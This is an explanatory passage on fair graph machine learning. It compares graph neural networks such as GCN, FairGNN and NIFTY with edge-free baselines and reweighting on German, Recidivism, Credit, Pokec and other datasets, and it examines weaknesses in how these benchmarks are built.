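Agarwal and colleagues built all three graphs for their tests of NIFTY. They converted the distance between two people's records into a similarity, 1/(1 + distance), and linked each person to everyone whose similarity was at least a set share of that person's highest: 80% for German, 60% for Recidivism and 70% for Credit. For example, if an applicant's closest match in German is at a distance of 1, their highest similarity is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.4, so the applicant is linked to everyone within a distance of 1.5. The average person has 44 edges in German, 34 in Recidivism and 96 in Credit.

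An edge in these graphs means only that two rows of the table are similar, so unlike a friendship, it adds no information that a classifier couldn't compute from the table. Such edges may still help when few people have labels, because averaging over similar records also uses the records of people without labels.

### Results without edges

Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, compared a GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses each person's features but no edges. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP, averaged over five runs.

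| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 70.4 / 4.8 |
| Recidivism | 88.1 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 7.4 | 84.5 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 73.4 / 4.4 | 73.5 / 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 2.4 | 64.5 / 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 70.3 / 1.9 | 62.4 / 6.2 |

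On the three similarity graphs, the MLP had a much smaller gap than the GCN and was about as accurate or more accurate. On German, FairGNN and NIFTY both had a smaller ΔSP than the MLP, although Qian and colleagues write that the MLP beat them on every measure on all three graphs. FairGNN's accuracy and F1 on German imply that it approved about 99% of clients, so its small gap is weak evidence of fairness.

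The MLP's result on Credit has the same weakness. Its ΔSP averaged 2.26 points with a standard deviation of 4.51, which is what five runs would give if four had no gap and one had a gap of 11.3 points. The accuracy figures fit the same pattern, with four runs at 77.9%, the score of a majority-class predictor. The rule for choosing the final network may be responsible. It picks the version with the smallest gaps among those within 10% of the best accuracy, F1 and AUC, and on Credit a network that gives everybody the same label can qualify. Still, the MLP's AUC was higher than the GCN's (71.4% against 67.6%), so the edges did not help the GCN rank people either.

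The Recidivism dataset gives stronger evidence that the edges are unnecessary, because the MLP was almost four points more accurate than the GCN and well above the accuracy of always predicting the majority class. It gives weaker evidence that the edges add bias. The groups' base rates are 41% and 34%, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 7.5 points, about the same as the GCN's. The MLP's ΔEO was 4.4 points and the GCN's was 4.3.

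Qian and colleagues also counted edges by the group and label at each end. In German, 59% of edges join people with the same label, compared with 58% expected by chance, so a client's neighbours reveal almost nothing about the client's credit risk. The figures are 74% and 66% for Credit, and 78% and 53% for Recidivism. The edges in Recidivism therefore carry information about the label, but the MLP could apparently get that information from the features.

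### Replacement graphs

Qian and colleagues altered all three graphs to make the edges more useful. In German, they removed 4,000 edges between people with different labels and added 2,500 between people with the same label. In Credit, their edge counts imply that they removed 300,000 edges between people with different labels. In Recidivism, they replaced about 40,000 edges between the groups with a similar number within groups, all joining people with the same label.

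They also generated two artificial graphs and collected two from Twitter. The Sport graph links basketball and baseball players who follow each other, with race as the sensitive attribute and the sport as the label. The Occupation graph links people in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the field as the label.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
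| Artificial 1 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 15.8 |
| Artificial 2 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 74.7 / 1.2 | 73.1 / 31.9 |
| German, altered | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 74.4 / 4.3 |
| Recidivism, altered | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 80.5 / 5.4 |
| Credit, altered | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 75.7 / 6.9 |
| Sport | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 94.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 70.2 |
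| Occupation | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 80.9 / 22.8 | 78.1 / 20.9 |

On every graph, the GCN was now more accurate than the MLP but had a larger ΔSP. FairGNN reduced the GCN's ΔSP on all seven graphs and stayed more accurate than the MLP, but the reduction was large only on Credit and the artificial graphs. NIFTY had the smallest ΔSP on German but increased the GCN's ΔSP on both artificial graphs.

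The first artificial graph shows how edges can create a gap between groups when base rates are equal. Qian and colleagues made edges most common among negatives in one group and among positives in the other. The GCN correctly classified 95% of those negatives and 92% of those positives, but only 79% of the negatives in the second group, so it gave that group too many positive predictions.

The altered graphs are less realistic because Qian and colleagues used the labels, apparently including those of the test nodes, to choose which edges to add and remove. A lender could not build such a graph without already knowing who would repay. The problem with Sport is that the label is positive for 92% of one racial group and 7% of the other. A perfect classifier would therefore have a ΔSP of 86 points, and one that predicted positives at equal rates for both groups could be at most about 57% accurate.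 By ΔEO, the GCN was fairer than the MLP on Sport, at 3.5 points against 9.0.

Qian and colleagues ran no pre-processing methods, so their graphs are better for comparing pre-processing with model-side interventions.

### Reweighting a table

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, tested a wider range of methods, including tabular ones that were designed for fairness. One is reweighting, which they credit to Calders and colleagues (2009). Like undersampling, it makes label and group independent in the training data, but it keeps everybody. In the standard version, each person's weight is the number of people their combination of group and label would contain if the two were independent, divided by the number it does contain. For the lender with 100 applicants in each group, half of whom would repay overall, independence would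 mean 50 people in every combination:

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 60 | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, would default | 40 | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, would repay | 40 | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, would default | 60 | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50 |

A mistake about someone in group B who would repay now counts 1.5 times as much as the same mistake about someone in group A. The classifier can be any model that can train on weighted examples, whether or not it uses a graph.

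### Tabular and graph methods side by side

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also propose a model-side method. They treat message passing as diffusion, in which differences between linked nodes fade over time, as heat evens out in a metal bar. A matrix called the Laplacian determines how fast each pattern of differences fades. When a slow-fading pattern matches group membership, the groups stay different. The method changes the Laplacian so that such patterns fade faster.

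They used NBA, the reduced Pokec graphs and two tabular datasets, German and Compas. Compas contains criminal records, and its sensitive attribute is race. The sensitive attribute in German is age here. They turned both tabular datasets into graphs by linking each person to the ten most similar people. Diag-FSF is the version of their method with the best balance of accuracy and parity, and XGBoost is a widely used classifier for tabular data, based on decision trees. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

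| Method | Average | NBA | Pokec-n | Pokec-z | German | Compas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.4 ± 3.0 / 8.6 ± 12.6 | 61.4 / 0.0 | 69.0 / 9.7 | 67.9 / 2.3 | 67.6 / 0.8 | 65.9 / 30.0 |
| Undersampling | 66.8 ± 2.7 / 3.7 ± 3.8 | 63.4 / 1.1 | 68.3 / 4.9 | 66.5 / 1.0 | 70.4 / 1.8 | 65.2 / 9.8 |
| FairDrop | 68.3 ± 2.0 / 9.1 ± 12.6 | 67.3 / 1.7 | 69.2 / 11.9 | 67.8 / 1.9 | 71.2 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 30.0 |
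| FairGNN | 68.0 ± 2.2 / 5.2 ± 5.3 | 65.4 / 1.1 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 67.9 / 4.2 | 71.2 / 0.0 | 66.9 / 13.0 |
| Diag-FSF | 70.2 ± 3.6 / 6.0 ± 5.3 | 75.3 / 3.9 | 68.1 / 7.0 | 68.9 / 2.9 | 72.4 / 1.4 | 66.2 / 14.7 |
| Reweighting, no graph | 70.3 ± 4.5 / 5.2 ± 5.1 | 64.4 / 5.0 | 70.3 / 0.3 | 71.1 / 0.3 | 76.8 / 9.2 | 69.0 / 11.3 |
| XGBoost, no graph | 70.0 ± 5.0 / 9.2 ± 7.1 | 67.3 / 6.3 | 70.7 / 6.2 | 71.3 / 1.8 | 77.2 / 11.7 | 63.6 / 20.3 |

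The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five datasets, so they mostly reflect differences between the datasets. They are too large to rank the methods by their averages. The differences in average ΔSP come mainly from Compas, where the groups' base rates differ by about 14 points. Without Compas, every average except XGBoost's is between 2.2 and 3.9 points, so undersampling's lead over FairGNN, reweighting and Diag-FSF is uncertain. But on Compas, undersampling and FairGNN clearly narrowed the GCN's gap, while FairDrop left it at 30 points.

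Some of the zeros come from constant predictions. The GCN has an F1 of zero on NBA, so it never correctly identified a high earner, and FairDrop and FairGNN approved everyone in German. Only the tabular methods were much more accurate on German than approving everyone, by about six points.

Reweighting and Diag-FSF also have nearly the same average accuracy, but only because Diag-FSF was 11 points more accurate on NBA, where the test set has only about 100 players. Reweighting was two to four points more accurate on the other four datasets. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues say Diag-FSF has the best overall trade-off, although reweighting does slightly better on their own measure, the distance from perfect accuracy and a ΔSP of zero.

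Reweighting's lead is also uncertain, because the appendix reports two different sets of results for it. In the second set of tables, its accuracy is three to five points lower on Pokec-n, Pokec-z and Compas, which puts it behind the GCN on both Pokec graphs. The two sets may use different underlying classifiers, since on Pokec the higher figures are close to XGBoost's and the lower ones are close to logistic regression's.

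The same tables give training times on one graphics card. On Pokec-n, reweighting took 0.5 seconds, undersampling 1.0, a GCN 1.4, Diag-FSF 9.5, FairGNN 10.9 and FairSIN 31.6. FairDrop took 6.6 seconds on Pokec-n but 0.7 on Pokec-z. These times are close to those of GAT on Pokec-n and GraphSAGE on Pokec-z, so the difference probably comes from the backbone.

### Why weak edges flatter edge deletion

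Deleting every edge turns a GCN into an MLP, because each node then averages only with itself. Qian and colleagues' comparison therefore gives a rough idea of what that would do. On Recidivism, deleting all edges would raise accuracy by 3.6 points and cut ΔSP by 6.7. On Pokec-z, it would lower accuracy by 4.2 points and cut ΔSP by only two.

A method that weakens the graph can thus look excellent on Recidivism, whichever edges it removes. A model-side method that preserves useful information from the edges gains no advantage there, because the features already provide that information. This may partly explain why FairDrop raised a GCN's accuracy on Recidivism but lowered it on Pokec-z in the BeMap tests. It does not explain why FairDrop also lowered accuracy on Credit.

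### Graphs whose edges carry information

The objection applies less to real social networks. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the GCN was more accurate than the MLP by 4.2 points on Pokec-z, 2.7 on Pokec-n, 3.1 on Occupation, and 28 on Sport, where 95% of edges join players of the same sport. Dai and Wang had already found a similar advantage on Pokec-z. Deleting edges from these graphs removes information that helps prediction, so these graphs are a fairer test of pre-processing and model-side interventions.

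Yet XGBoost, which also ignores edges, was more accurate than the GCN on both Pokec graphs in Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' tests, by 1.6 and 3.4 points. The two findings are compatible, because comparing a GCN with an MLP, a similar network, shows roughly what the edges add, whereas XGBoost may make better use of the features. The tests also used reduced Pokec graphs with only 10 or 11 friends per person, compared with 16 to 18 in the full versions that Qian and colleagues used.

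There is less evidence for knowledge graphs. In Sasaki's benchmark, a plain GCN beat the majority-class level by 18 points on YAGO but fell below it on DBpedia. Sasaki ran no model without edges, so it is unknown how much of the gain on YAGO came from the edges. A tabular baseline would help answer this and would take little time to train. XGBoost trained in under 0.6 seconds on each of the four datasets for which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues list separate times.
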